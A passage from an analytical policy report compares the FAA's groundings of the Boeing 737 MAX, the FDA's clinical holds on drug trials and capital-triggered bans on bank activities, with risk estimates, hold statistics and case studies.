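Some of Elwell's own engineers disagreed. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that individual engineers in the Seattle office had recommended a grounding because the two accidents looked alike to them, NBC San Diego reports. On 12 March, one engineer drafted a preliminary analysis that put the risk at more than 13 times the level in the agency's guidelines. An FAA official wrote in a note at the time, quoted by Shepardson, that the analysis implied a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days.

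Elwell changed his position less than a day after his statement. The FAA had received satellite tracking data on the Ethiopian flight on 11 March and worked on it until the early hours of 13 March. That morning Boeing asked for an urgent call with Bahrami. It showed him that the paths of the two flights were similar and told him that an actuator that moves the flaps had been found in the wreckage in the retracted position. Flaps are panels that pilots extend from the wings for takeoff and landing, and MCAS works only when they are retracted. Bahrami went to Elwell's office and told him that they needed to ground the fleet.

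President Trump announced the grounding that afternoon (Reints, *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*, 2019). The FAA had last grounded a new aircraft type in 2013, after battery fires on the Boeing 787 that killed nobody (Axios, *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft*, 2019).

Elwell used a power to issue orders that take effect immediately when an emergency affects air safety and requires immediate action. The law does not require a given probability of a crash or proof of a cause, so he could lawfully have acted on 11 or 12 March if he had judged that two similar-looking crashes of a new aircraft amounted to an emergency. He wanted a physical link between the crashes because that was FAA practice.

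### Working through the risk figures

Fifteen crashes over 30 years is 0.5 a year, but that rate is for the expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft. In March 2019 there were only 387. If the risk rises in proportion to the number of aircraft, the estimate implies 0.5 × 387 ÷ 4,800, or about 0.04 crashes a year, which is one every 25 years. Over the roughly seven months until the expected fix, the chance of a crash would have been a little over 2%.

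The figure of 15 crashes assumed that the defect would stay in place for 30 years, but the FAA planned to have it repaired sooner. By the agency's own numbers, its December decision accepted a risk of about 1 in 40 of losing an airliner before the repair was ready. That makes the decision easier to understand, though the risk was still high for a known defect in a passenger aircraft.

The estimate turned out to be much too low. The MAX entered passenger service in May 2017, and the fleet had grown to about 240 by the Lion Air crash. If deliveries were steady, the fleet had accumulated about 280 aircraft-years of service by the second crash. At five flights a day, a reasonable assumption for a short-haul airliner, that is about 510,000 flights, which gives a rate of 3.9 crashes per million flights. Assuming four or six flights a day would give 4.9 or 3.3. The normal rate of fatal accidents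 for commercial jets in the 2010s was well under one per million flights, so the MAX's rate was at least three times the normal rate and probably much higher.

The different estimates are easier to compare when converted to the fleet of 387 aircraft:

| Basis | Crashes per year for 387 aircraft |
|---|---|
| FAA estimate, December 2018 | 0.04 |
| FAA engineer's draft, 12 March 2019 | 1.7 |
| Actual record, May 2017 to 10 March 2019 | 2.8 |

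The engineer's figure comes from treating a 25% chance in 60 days as a constant daily risk. The risk calculated from the actual record is probably too high, because two crashes are a small sample and the count stops on the day of the second. But even after a large correction, it would be far above the December estimate.

The weakest assumption in that estimate was that 99 pilots in 100 would cope when a bad sensor set off MCAS. Investigators knew of three flights on which this had happened: the two that crashed and the earlier Lion Air flight. If only 1 crew in 100 failed, the chance that at least two of the three flights would crash was about 1 in 3,400. Investigators look hardest at flights that end badly, so other crews may have handled the fault without anyone recording it, but the assumption would be plausible only if there had been a great many of them.

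Boeing had evidence that pilots could take longer to respond to an MCAS failure than FAA guidance assumed. In a simulator in 2012, one of the company's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser in four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing had shared the test result with the FAA. The inspector general found that the FAA also lacked quantifiable data on how pilots react to abnormal situations, according to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*. A separate independent review of the agency's risk assessments made 13 recommendations for improving them, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX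 risk assessment*.

The second crash was evidence that the FAA's risk estimate was wrong. On the FAA's December figures, the chance of another MCAS crash in the 132 days after the Lion Air crash was about 1 in 85. When an event that unlikely appears to have happened, it makes sense to doubt the estimate before the investigation is complete. The Ethiopian crash could have had an unrelated cause, but this reasoning supports the regulators who grounded the MAX without waiting for investigators to examine the wreckage.

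### What the order stopped

Elwell's order applied to US airlines wherever they flew, and to anyone flying a MAX in US territory. US airlines had only 74 of the 387 aircraft in the fleet. Other governments and airlines had made their own decisions to ground the rest. The FAA's special permits allowed test and repair flights, as well as flights to move empty aircraft to storage.

The order prohibited flying the MAX but not manufacturing it. Boeing kept building aircraft that it could not deliver, until it chose to pause production. By November 2020 it had 450 finished but undelivered aircraft, according to Business Traveler's *FAA Lifts Ban on 737 Max* (2020). That was more than the number in service when the grounding began, and all 450 would need the same repairs as those already in service.

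### From a general ban to a list of repairs

The order set no condition for ending the ban except the end of the emergency. In later statements the FAA gave a more specific condition, that its safety experts must be satisfied that the aircraft met certification standards. On 1 April 2019 it expected Boeing's final software package within weeks, but in June it found another potential risk that Boeing had to address. Boeing had at first concentrated on when MCAS activates and resets. The FAA then widened its review to the larger system that automatically adjusts the stabiliser.

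Meeting certification standards was an awkward test because the original MAX had already passed it. In a February 2019 draft review, the FAA office that oversees Boeing had found no breach of the rules in MCAS's approval. The House committee concluded that the rules were inadequate. In its work on the repairs, the FAA added a stricter requirement that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. This removed the need to guess how many pilots would react in time.

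The FAA identified seven safety issues and approved a remedy for each.

| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could activate MCAS | The software compares both sensors and blocks MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS could activate repeatedly | It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high |
| Repeated commands could overpower the pilots | A limit leaves enough control for pilots to fly with the column alone |
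| Crews could not manage the failure and its side effects | Eight new or revised emergency procedures, and more training |
| The sensor-disagreement alert did not work on every aircraft | The alert is standard on all of them |
| A rare computer fault could also move the stabiliser wrongly | A monitor detects wrong commands and shuts them down |
| A repairer could return a miscalibrated sensor to service | An extra check after repair, and a sensor test on every aircraft before it flies again |

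Only some of these items concern what went wrong on the two flights. Boeing and the FAA found the computer fault when they studied the whole system, and the FAA considered the fault extremely unlikely to occur. Boeing also had to reroute wiring that did not meet the FAA's separation rules. Like the Commerce Department in June 2026, the FAA asked for more than a fix to the original defect. But the FAA's extra demands all concerned the safety of the same aircraft, and it published them before they became binding.

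FAA and Boeing pilots flew three days of certification tests from 29 June to 1 July 2020. On 3 August the FAA released a proposed airworthiness directive listing the design changes, with 45 days for public comment after its publication in the Federal Register. In September, regulators and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the EU tried out the proposed pilot training near London. The FAA published draft training requirements on 6 October and took comments until 2 November. Airlines and pilots could therefore read the conditions for lifting the grounding, and object to them, more than three months before it ended. They could not see all the supporting evidence, and some outsiders went to court over the technical records.

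Outsiders had reason to want a closer look at the recertification. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times, which the earlier estimate had gotten wrong. The damage was probably limited, since the new design depends much less on fast reactions, but this is still a serious weakness in a process meant to restore confidence in the FAA's independence from Boeing.

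On 18 November 2020, Steve Dickson, by then head of the FAA, signed the order lifting the ban. He had taken the new training and flown the aircraft himself. The grounding was the longest of a jetliner in US history, according to *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* (Levin, 2020).

No airline could resume flights that day, however. The FAA's *Rescission of Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2020) ended the ban on US-registered aircraft only when the Federal Register published the final airworthiness directive. From then on, operators could not fly an existing aircraft until they had done the work the directive required. In a notice to foreign regulators, the FAA (2020) listed the main tasks, which included new software, revised flight procedures, rerouted wiring, a sensor test and an operational readiness flight. Airlines also faced tighter limits on flying with certain equipment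 out of order.

The directive replaced a ban on the whole type with conditions that each operator could meet separately. An airline had to meet the conditions before flying its aircraft again, but it did not have to wait for its competitors. The directive was also public and permanent, so any later owner could check what the aircraft needed.

The FAA kept direct control over two other conditions for the return to service. Its inspectors were to review every newly built MAX in person before issuing its airworthiness certificate (FAA, 2020). The agency also had to approve each US airline's training programme, which included simulator sessions on MCAS failures. *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) reports that American Airlines planned to resume some flights by late December, and United and Southwest in early 2021.

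These decisions applied only to US airlines and US-registered aircraft. Foreign regulators had traditionally acted in line with the FAA, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. ends Boeing 737 MAX flight ban after crash probes* (2020). This time they examined Boeing's data themselves, and each decided when to let the aircraft fly again. The FAA could share its evidence and recommend that they adopt its directive, but it could not end their bans.

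### The much shorter grounding of 2024

In January 2024 the FAA grounded part of the MAX family again, after a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in flight. A door plug is a panel that fills an exit the airline does not need. The order covered 171 aircraft and ended in under three weeks, when the FAA approved a method of inspecting them.

Inspectors had to check specific bolts, guide tracks and fittings, examine both door plugs and dozens of related parts, and tighten the fasteners. Operators then had to correct anything abnormal. The FAA let an aircraft fly again once this work had confirmed that the aircraft matched its original design.

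The 2019 grounding lasted longer than the 2024 one mainly because of the kind of defect. In 2019 the approved design was unsafe, so Boeing had to change it and the FAA had to certify the changes. In 2024 the design was sound, and the doubt was whether Boeing had assembled each aircraft correctly. A mechanic could settle that by using a checklist to compare the aircraft with the existing design, so nobody had to negotiate a new standard while the aircraft stood idle.

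The FAA dealt separately with the causes of the poor assembly. It barred Boeing from expanding MAX production and began an audit of the 737-9 production line and its suppliers. The production limit was also a freeze, though Boeing could continue at its existing rate. Handling the two problems separately let the agency return inspected aircraft to service while keeping pressure on Boeing. In 2019, by contrast, it had stopped the flights and left the production rate to Boeing.

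### Whether the FAA acted too late

The House committee accused the FAA and Boeing of gambling with public safety after the Lion Air crash. It relied largely on the December estimate, which predicted more deaths but did not lead to a grounding. At a hearing in December 2019, FAA Administrator Dickson replied that the agency had believed its emergency directive was enough (AIAA, *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee*, 2019). He also called the FAA a "data-driven organization" and said it had not known the root cause of the crash.

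In a fuller written answer, Dickson later told the committee that after the Lion Air crash the FAA knew a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down, and had already decided that the permanent solution was a design change. The committee considers this a contradiction of his earlier answer. The two answers are compatible if "root cause" means the complete explanation, including why the sensor was faulty, which investigators took a year to establish. But the FAA did not need that explanation to see that one faulty sensor could bring down an aircraft.

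The inspector general's 2023 report is less critical of the FAA's conduct in the days after the second crash. According to CNN (2023), the report found that the FAA had followed its usual process in waiting for detailed data, but called the agency's processes "outdated". Emails from the time support the officials' explanation that they wanted better data before deciding. Engineers recommended a grounding and did not immediately get one. Some news reports claimed that managers had overruled them, which is accurate in that sense, but it doesn't show that managers ignored the evidence.

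The delay in March probably mattered less than the decision in December. By the engineer's draft figures, the worldwide fleet faced a risk of about 0.5% a day. US airlines had a fifth of the aircraft, so each extra day they flew them carried a risk of about 1 in 1,000. This was a poor risk to take when much of the world had already stopped flying the MAX, but it lasted only a few days. The December decision left a growing fleet exposed for three months, until a crash killed 157 people.

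The FAA's preference for data is reasonable, since groundings are expensive and an agency that grounded aircraft on every suspicion would soon lose credibility. But officials asked for much stronger evidence of danger than of safety. They treated the lack of an established link between the crashes as a reason to keep the aircraft flying, while accepting an almost untested assumption about pilots. To ground the aircraft in December, they would have had to give more weight to their uncertainty about the pilots.

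The inspector general recommended that the FAA document how it makes urgent decisions such as grounding a fleet, and the agency agreed, according to HSToday. The FAA has since faced a similar problem, an engine fault that led to two smoke incidents on MAX aircraft in 2023. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports that the inspector general again found the FAA had followed its policy, but called for further assessment. The permanent repair was still pending, and the inspector general warned that pilots remained "vulnerable" without better guidance from the FAA.

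## Clinical holds on drug trials

The FAA rarely grounds a type of aircraft, and in 2019 its officials imposed a grounding before they had worked out what would end it. The FDA stops drug trials hundreds of times a year, so it follows a written procedure with deadlines. The rules are in section 312.42 of its regulations. Since 1997 they have also been backed by section 505(i)(3) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the agency stop a trial when the drug poses an unreasonable risk to the participants, or for other reasons the agency sets out in regulations.

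### Thirty days of silence

An investigational new drug application (IND) describes how the sponsor makes the drug, what the drug did in animals or laboratory tests, and how the first trial will run. eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, the current text of the rules, lets the sponsor ship the unapproved drug for testing in people once 30 days have passed without a hold, even if nobody at the FDA has signed an approval.

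Some sponsors get a letter from the FDA confirming that they may proceed, and others hear nothing. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States* (2026), the report of an industry-funded roundtable, describes investors who distrust the FDA's silence and trial sites that refuse to start without a letter. Their caution has some basis, because the FDA has occasionally sent comments after the 30-day review period ended.

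### Grounds that widen with the trial

New drugs usually go through three phases of testing. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety in a small group of people, while Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials test whether the drug works. The FDA has more grounds for stopping the later trials.

| Type of trial | Grounds for a hold |
|---|---|
| Phase 1 | An unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury; unqualified investigators; a misleading or incomplete brochure for investigators; too little information to assess the risks; excluding men or women who could have children from a trial for a life-threatening disease, because of a risk to fertility or offspring |
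| Phase 2 or 3 | Any of the above, or a plan clearly too poor in design to meet its stated objectives |
| Trials not designed to be adequate and well controlled | Any of the above, or several others, such as drawing patients away from a better-designed trial or testing a drug when another looks more promising |

The design ground protects patients from taking risks in a large trial that can't show whether a drug works. The FDA can also treat a manufacturing fault as a design fault. Kweder and Hilscher (2024), in *Reducing The Number Of Clinical Holds On Cell And Gene Therapies*, cite draft FDA guidance on potency, a product's ability to have its intended effect. If a sponsor can't assure its product's potency, a Phase 2 or 3 trial can't provide good evidence of effectiveness, and the FDA may stop it.

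None of these grounds has a numerical threshold, and the FDA can impose a hold before anyone has been hurt. The FDA gives examples of each problem it has in mind, such as impurities that suggest a health hazard, or a plan to dose all the participants at once when the drug might cause an unpredictable acute reaction.

### Notice, reasons and scope

The FDA must try to settle the problem with the sponsor before it issues a hold, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. It can give the order by telephone, but within 30 days it must send a written explanation that identifies the trials affected and briefly gives the basis for the hold. The statute also requires the agency to specify the information it relied on.

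A full hold stops every trial under the IND. A partial hold stops only some of them, or part of one, such as a higher dose or a younger age group. Even a partial hold can do lasting damage to a trial. *Intrathecal Onasemnogene Abeparvovec for Sitting, Nonambulatory Patients with Spinal Muscular Atrophy* describes a gene therapy trial that had enrolled only 4 of its planned 24 high-dose patients when the FDA put that group on hold. An animal study had found damage to nerve cells near the spinal cord. The FDA lifted the hold on 30 July 2021 on the basis of longer animal studies, but the last patient had already finished the trial in May.

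A partial hold can also have a larger effect than its wording suggests. In December 2019 the FDA imposed one on the drug palovarotene for patients under 14, because it feared that their bones would stop growing too early. According to *Palovarotene for patients with multiple hereditary exostosis*, the order stopped all recruitment and dosing in a trial for an inherited bone disease. The trial ended permanently less than four months later.

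### Getting a hold lifted

To restart a trial, the sponsor must send the FDA a complete response, which is a written answer to every deficiency in the hold letter. The FDA must then reply within 30 days, a deadline that Congress made law in 1997, according to the agency's 1998 rule update. The 30 days begin only when the response is complete, so a sponsor that answers four of five deficiencies may be no closer to restarting.

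The sponsor may not resume a trial on hold until the FDA gives permission, even if the agency misses its 30-day deadline to respond. A new trial, by contrast, may begin if the FDA does not respond. Requiring permission to resume is a sensible safeguard against restarting a dangerous trial through an administrative oversight, but it also means that the deadline does not limit the length of the hold.

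If every trial under an IND stays on hold for a year or more, the FDA may move the application to inactive status. A sponsor can turn to an ombudsman or use dispute procedures, but both are inside the FDA. A few companies have sued instead, including Vanda Pharmaceuticals over a partial hold. Regenxbio sued in November 2019, claiming that the FDA had given no reasoned explanation for holding a trial without warning, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023). The FDA lifted the hold two months later, but the timing alone doesn't show that the lawsuit was the reason.

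### How often the FDA imposes holds

The most complete figures on new applications are from fiscal year 2013, when the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 first-time INDs. It put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within 30 days. Manufacturing problems were the most common reason, followed by clinical and then toxicology concerns. The hold rate was similar for rare and common diseases, and for commercial and research sponsors. More than half of these 125 INDs became active within a year.

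A later FDA study of cancer drugs found a similar rate. The agency put 75 (7.8%) of the 956 products with INDs filed from 2014 to 2017 on hold, according to the blog Awesome Capital (2024). In two-thirds of these cases, a Phase 1 trial had not yet begun.

The total number of holds is higher because the FDA can also stop trials that are already running. Pink Sheet found through a freedom of information request that the drug centre imposed 380 holds in fiscal year 2022, 259 of them full and 121 partial. That was the most in 12 years, up from 234 in 2018. The FDA's centre for biological products, which include vaccines and gene therapies, imposed 115 in calendar year 2022. Together these make 495, but the Wall Street Journal reported 747 for the same year, based on its own information request. The counting rules probably differ, but neither published account explains the gap.

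The Journal also found that holds rose by 66% between 2014 and 2021 while applications for trials rose by 43%, so holds per application rose by about 16% (1.66 ÷ 1.43). Most of the increase in holds came from the growth in applications, and only part from stricter reviewers or weaker filings.

Holds on gene and cell therapies fell from 147 in 2018 to 70 in 2022, even though research in the field grew. In 2023 the biologics centre imposed 40 by August, the latest month in Pink Sheet's count.

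### How long holds last

Most information on how long holds last comes from holds that companies have announced. Kweder and Hilscher cite an analysis of 33 announced holds on gene and cell therapies from 2020 to 2022. The FDA had lifted about 80% of them by the end of the study, after an average of 6.2 months, though some lasted more than 19 months. The most common trigger was a patient's death or another harmful event, and the FDA most often asked for a change to the trial plan. Manufacturing problems took an average of 8.4 months to resolve, compared with four to six months for other causes. The Reagan-Udall Foundation cites a different study of investigational new drug applications for gene and cell therapies, in which manufacturing problems took about six months to resolve.

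The average hold lasts 6.2 months, or about 189 days. The FDA may take up to 60 of those days, 30 to explain the hold and 30 to answer the sponsor's complete response. If the sponsor's first response succeeds, the sponsor has spent at least four months investigating, gathering data or negotiating. Faster FDA replies would therefore shorten a typical hold by two months at most.

These averages are based on a small and unusual sample. A poster by Venkatesh and Pacifici at the University of Southern California lists 94 holds on all kinds of drugs between January 2020 and January 2024, also with an average length of 6.2 months. They attributed 48 to clinical concerns, 27 to manufacturing and 19 to laboratory or animal data. But they acknowledge in CGTLive's *Cell and Gene Therapy Trials Face Disproportionate Amount of Clinical Holds* (2024) that only publicly traded companies have to tell shareholders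 about a hold. The FDA imposed 70 holds on gene and cell therapies in 2022, more than twice as many as the analysis of announced holds found in three years. The missing cases may well include many disputes over paperwork, which would help explain why deaths and injuries are the main reasons for the announced holds, while manufacturing was the most common reason in the complete count for 2013.

Announced holds also overstate gene therapy's share of all holds. Kweder and Hilscher repeat an estimate that gene and cell therapies account for 40% of all FDA holds but only 2% of registered trials. In Pink Sheet's official counts for 2022, they accounted for 70 of 495 holds, or 14%, which is still far above their share of trials.

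### A gene-editing trial stopped and restarted

The FDA placed a clinical hold on two Phase 3 trials run by Intellia Therapeutics after a patient fell seriously ill in October 2025. The company was testing nex-z, a one-time gene-editing treatment for transthyretin amyloidosis, a disease in which a misfolded protein builds up in the body. The MAGNITUDE trial was for patients with heart damage, and MAGNITUDE-2 was for those with nerve damage. AABB's *FDA Places Clinical Hold on Intellia’s Gene Therapy Trials Following Patient Hospitalization* (2025) reports that more than 650 people had enrolled in MAGNITUDE and 47 in MAGNITUDE-2. About 450 had received the treatment.

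A man in his 80s went into hospital with very high levels of liver enzymes, a sign of liver damage. The trial plans already listed this as an event that would require a pause. In October, the FDA put both trials on hold, although the patient was in only one of them. This meant its written explanation was due by the end of November.

The patient died. In January Intellia's chief executive, John Leonard, said an investigation had found that an infection unrelated to the liver problem caused the death, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *FDA releases hold on second of Intellia’s ATTR-CM gene therapy trials*. OTS's *Phase 3 Trials of Intellia’s Nex-z CRISPR Therapy Resume* (2026) is less definite, reporting that the company blamed the patient's other illnesses and "not just the therapy". Both accounts come from Intellia, and the liver damage was concerning either way.

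The FDA lifted the hold on MAGNITUDE-2 in late January 2026, after Intellia agreed to more liver tests (NeurologyLive, *FDA Lifts Clinical Hold on Intellia’s Trial for Gene Editing Therapy Nex-Z*, 2026). If the agency met its 30-day deadline for replying, it received Intellia's complete response no earlier than late December, so about two of the hold's three months went into finding out what had happened and agreeing on changes.

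MAGNITUDE stayed on hold longer, for about four months. BriefGlance's *FDA Lifts Clinical Hold on Intellia’s MAGNITUDE Phase 3 Trial for ATTR-CM* lists three changes to the trial: closer liver monitoring, guidance on short courses of steroids, and new rules to exclude some patients. None of them altered the drug. The FAA had ended the MAX grounding by requiring a safer design, whereas the FDA accepted that nex-z might still injure the liver and relied on excluding some patients and catching any injury early in the rest.

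### Sarepta's refusal to stop shipping Elevidys

A clinical hold stops trials but can't take an approved drug off the market. In July 2025 the FDA had concerns about both ongoing trials and an approved drug, and it handled them differently on the same day.

Sarepta Therapeutics sells Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that progressively destroys muscle. Elevidys uses a modified virus to carry a gene into the body. The company was also testing treatments based on the same virus for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy. Three patients had died of acute liver failure. Two were young people with Duchenne who could no longer walk, and the third was an adult in a limb-girdle trial, according to AABB's *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths* (2025). The public learned of the third death from the media on 17 July, a day before Sarepta told investors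 (Pharmaceutical Technology's *Sarepta halts Elevidys shipments following FDA pressure*).

On 18 July the FDA placed the limb-girdle trials on clinical hold because of an unreasonable and significant risk to participants. The hold was binding but had little immediate effect. Sarepta had paused most of the programmes two days earlier in a restructuring and had finished dosing patients in the one it kept, Global Genes reports.

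FDA leaders also met Sarepta that day and asked it to voluntarily stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, arguing that the data showed no new safety signal for patients who could still walk, and said it would keep supplying them. It was free to do so because the FDA had only made a request. To force Sarepta to stop, the agency would have had to take formal action against the product's licence.

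Three days later Sarepta changed its mind and announced a temporary pause from the close of business on 22 July. Its chief executive, Doug Ingram, called the decision painful because patients with Duchenne were losing muscle every day. He explained that the company needed a productive working relationship with the FDA (Sarepta Therapeutics, 2025). Sarepta depended heavily on the agency, which was reviewing the safety label for Elevidys and had just revoked a designation covering the virus technology.

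The FDA soon allowed shipments to resume, but only for patients who could walk. CHKD's *FDA Lifts Hold on ELEVIDYS for Ambulatory Duchenne Patients* (2025), a hospital notice of 29 July, calls the pause a hold, although the shipments had never been under a clinical hold. The effect was the same for a family waiting for treatment, but Sarepta could have resumed shipments without permission if it had accepted a worse dispute with the FDA. The administration says it also began with a request to Anthropic in June 2026, but when Anthropic refused, it issued a binding order the same day.

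### Holds that outsiders never hear about

The FDA does not normally announce holds, and its confidentiality rules limit what it can tell outsiders about an unapproved drug. Patients and competing researchers therefore depend on what the sponsor chooses or is required to disclose. Kweder and Hilscher, whose firm advises drug companies, note that the FDA may base its advice to one sponsor on problems in another's trial without being able to share the details. A second company could repeat an error that the agency has already seen.

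The agency shares some lessons in general terms, through guidance, public committee meetings and conference talks about unnamed products. It also has evidence that companies' own announcements are a poor substitute for disclosure by the agency. FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) cites an internal analysis from 2015, which found that when the agency declined to approve companies' drugs, the companies left 85% of its concerns about safety and effectiveness out of their announcements. The analysis did not cover holds, but a company with a stopped trial has much the same reason to leave things out.

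The FDA does not appear to have begun publishing hold letters. It started publishing letters declining to approve drugs, and released more than 200 in 2025. These are called complete response letters, but they are different from a sponsor's complete response to a hold. In April 2026 the FDA paused these releases after an unnamed company complained that the agency had published confidential commercial information (Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026)). Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argues in RAPS's *Expert: FDA’s real-time release of CRLs may violate law* that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the agency's own regulations. The same objection would apply to most hold letters.

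The FDA's plans for greater openness, published in October 2026, would not change this. *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development* (Studna, 2026), a summary of the plans, lists five areas for disclosure but does not mention hold letters. The agency is encouraging sponsors to announce an IND when they file it, and estimates that companies or third parties already disclose about 96% of INDs for novel drugs. The existence of most applications is therefore already public, though a hold letter may also contain manufacturing details that a company could reasonably want to protect. In November, the release of rejection letters still appeared to be paused, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026).

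In August 2026 the FDA agreed to share non-public information with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies and can compare their public statements with what the FDA knows. This may help investors indirectly, but it would not help patients in a private company's trial.

### Standards that sponsors have to guess

Companies have complained about the grounds for holds since the FDA first wrote them down. The FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, the agency's explanation of its 1987 rules, records objections to the criteria and the procedure. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, told Pink Sheet that reviewers may start asking questions on the 29th day and end up demanding something like a small marketing application. He said some trials never come off hold, even after several rounds of questions. Two members of Congress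 complained in 2023 that the biologics centre was imposing holds over problems it could have settled by talking to the sponsor.

Peter Marks, then head of that centre, blamed the growing number of trials, inexperienced sponsors and applications with important information missing. He also acknowledged that his staff had too much work, which partly supports the critics. Kweder and Hilscher suggest that a reviewer without time to resolve a question within 30 days may resort to a hold, and the FDA had trouble hiring because biotechnology companies pay more.

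At the 2026 roundtable, companies reported that some FDA divisions were more flexible than others in comparable cases. Some had agreed with a division on which patients to enrol, but received materially different comments after filing. The companies asked for every hold letter to state the deficiency, its legal basis and a way to fix it, and for a chance to respond before the FDA acts. FDA procedure already provides for written reasons and, except in urgent cases, a discussion beforehand. If the companies are right, the FDA often follows this procedure only loosely.

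HHS, the department that oversees the FDA, has since conceded much of the argument. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), an HHS plan, admits that the agency "has not clearly communicated its requirements" for first trials in people, so sponsors had to guess, and many sent more data than the FDA needed. Some sent more than six months of data on a drug's stability, when the FDA needed only enough to cover the trial. The FDA has now put its Phase 1 requirements on dedicated web pages, opened a contact centre for questions, and launched a pilot programme in which reviewers look at parts of an IND as the sponsor finishes them. These measures should prevent some avoidable holds, especially over manufacturing, where the agency can specify what data it wants. They will help less with judgements about whether a risk is "unreasonable", which depend on how sick the patients are and what other treatments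 they have.

### The cost of delay to patients

A hold on a useful drug makes patients wait for it, and a small company may run out of money before the drug reaches them. Some drugs do win approval after a hold, including three gene therapies from Bluebird Bio. In one case, the FDA stopped treatment of patients under 18 because one of them had persistent anaemia. The hold lasted a year, and the anaemia turned out to be caused by an inherited condition that doctors could screen for.

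The direct delay from clinical holds appears small compared with the time taken by other steps in starting a trial. If the FDA holds 8.9% of new INDs for an average of 6.2 months, the average application loses roughly 17 days. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because nearly half of the INDs on hold in 2013 were not active a year later. According to HHS, sponsors take an average of 380 days from requesting a first meeting with the FDA to filing the IND. Ethics reviews and hospital contracts can add up to 13 months afterwards.

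Fear of a hold causes some of that earlier delay. A hold damages a company's reputation and finances, so sponsors run extra studies to avoid one, and HHS thinks asking only for what is necessary could save 6 to 12 months. Companies also told the Reagan-Udall Foundation that this fear affects whether they run early trials in the United States or abroad. They proposed that when the FDA wants more information before anyone has taken a drug, it should issue a "notice of additional information requested" instead of a clinical hold. The trial would still have to wait, but investors might be less alarmed.

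## Bans on new activities by banks

Halting a whole bank would cut depositors off from money they need every day, so regulators more often let the existing business run and forbid the bank to add to it. In the United States, some of these bans follow automatically from a fall in the bank's capital, while others depend on what supervisors think of its management. Regulators in India and Singapore have imposed similar bans on banks whose computer systems kept failing. In 2022 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, began asking banks by letter to hold off on cryptocurrency business, without formally ordering them to.

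### A ban triggered by falling capital

Congress created prompt corrective action after regulators had let many failing savings institutions keep operating in the hope that they would recover. The law sorts banks into five categories, from well capitalised to critically undercapitalised. Regulators set most of the boundaries by regulation, using at least two measures: capital as a share of total assets, and capital as a share of assets weighted by risk. A bank that misses the minimum on either is undercapitalised.

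If the minimum on the first measure is 4%, a bank with $10 billion in assets needs $400 million of capital. If losses leave it with $390 million, the ban on new lines of business takes effect, and the bank also needs approval to open a branch or buy a stake in another company. The ban applies without any finding that the bank is badly run or that the new business is dangerous. The bank can calculate what would end the ban: about $10 million of new capital or the sale of $250 million of assets.

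Under the U.S. Code, an undercapitalised bank generally has 45 days to submit a plan for rebuilding its capital, and the regulator has 60 days to decide on it. The plan must set capital targets for each year and list the types of business the bank will do. The regulator may not accept a plan that rests on unrealistic assumptions or would appreciably increase the bank's risk. If both sides use all their time, the bank waits 105 days before it can seek approval for a new business in the usual way. Until then, it can only try to persuade the FDIC's board that the new business would help resolve its problems at the lowest long-term cost to the deposit insurance fund.

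The bank may continue its existing business, but its average total assets may not grow from one quarter to the next unless the regulator has accepted its plan, the growth fits the plan and the bank's capital ratio is rising fast enough. Without this rule, a bank barred from new lines of business could take the same risks by expanding an old one.

A bank might need only one good quarter to get back above the capital minimum. The law partly guards against a brief recovery by requiring any company that controls the bank to guarantee that the bank will carry out the plan. The guarantee lasts until the bank has had adequate capital on average in each of four consecutive quarters, and the company's liability cannot exceed 5% of the bank's assets.

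If capital falls significantly below the minimum, the regulator must also impose at least one measure of its choice from a list that includes making the bank sell shares or dismiss its directors.

### Examiners' ratings as a trigger

Section 4(m) of the Bank Holding Company Act applies to financial groups that own banks. They may also run businesses like insurance and securities underwriting, as long as they stay well capitalised and well managed. If the Federal Reserve notifies a group that it no longer qualifies, neither the group nor its affiliates may start any additional activity of this kind without the Fed's approval. According to the rule's text on LegalFix, the group has 180 days to correct the problem, or longer if the Fed permits. After that, the Fed may order it to give up its banks.

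The group normally keeps its existing businesses while it fixes the problems, although the Fed may impose further limits on those businesses. The ban depends on whether a bank is well capitalised and well managed. Anyone with the accounts can calculate whether it is well capitalised, but whether it is well managed depends mainly on the ratings examiners give it after an inspection.

When a ban depends on fixed capital thresholds, a bank knows in advance what would trigger it, officials can't spare a favoured bank or single out a disliked one, and nobody has to negotiate over what would end it. But capital falls only after a bank has recorded its losses, so a bank can take bad risks for years before the ban applies.

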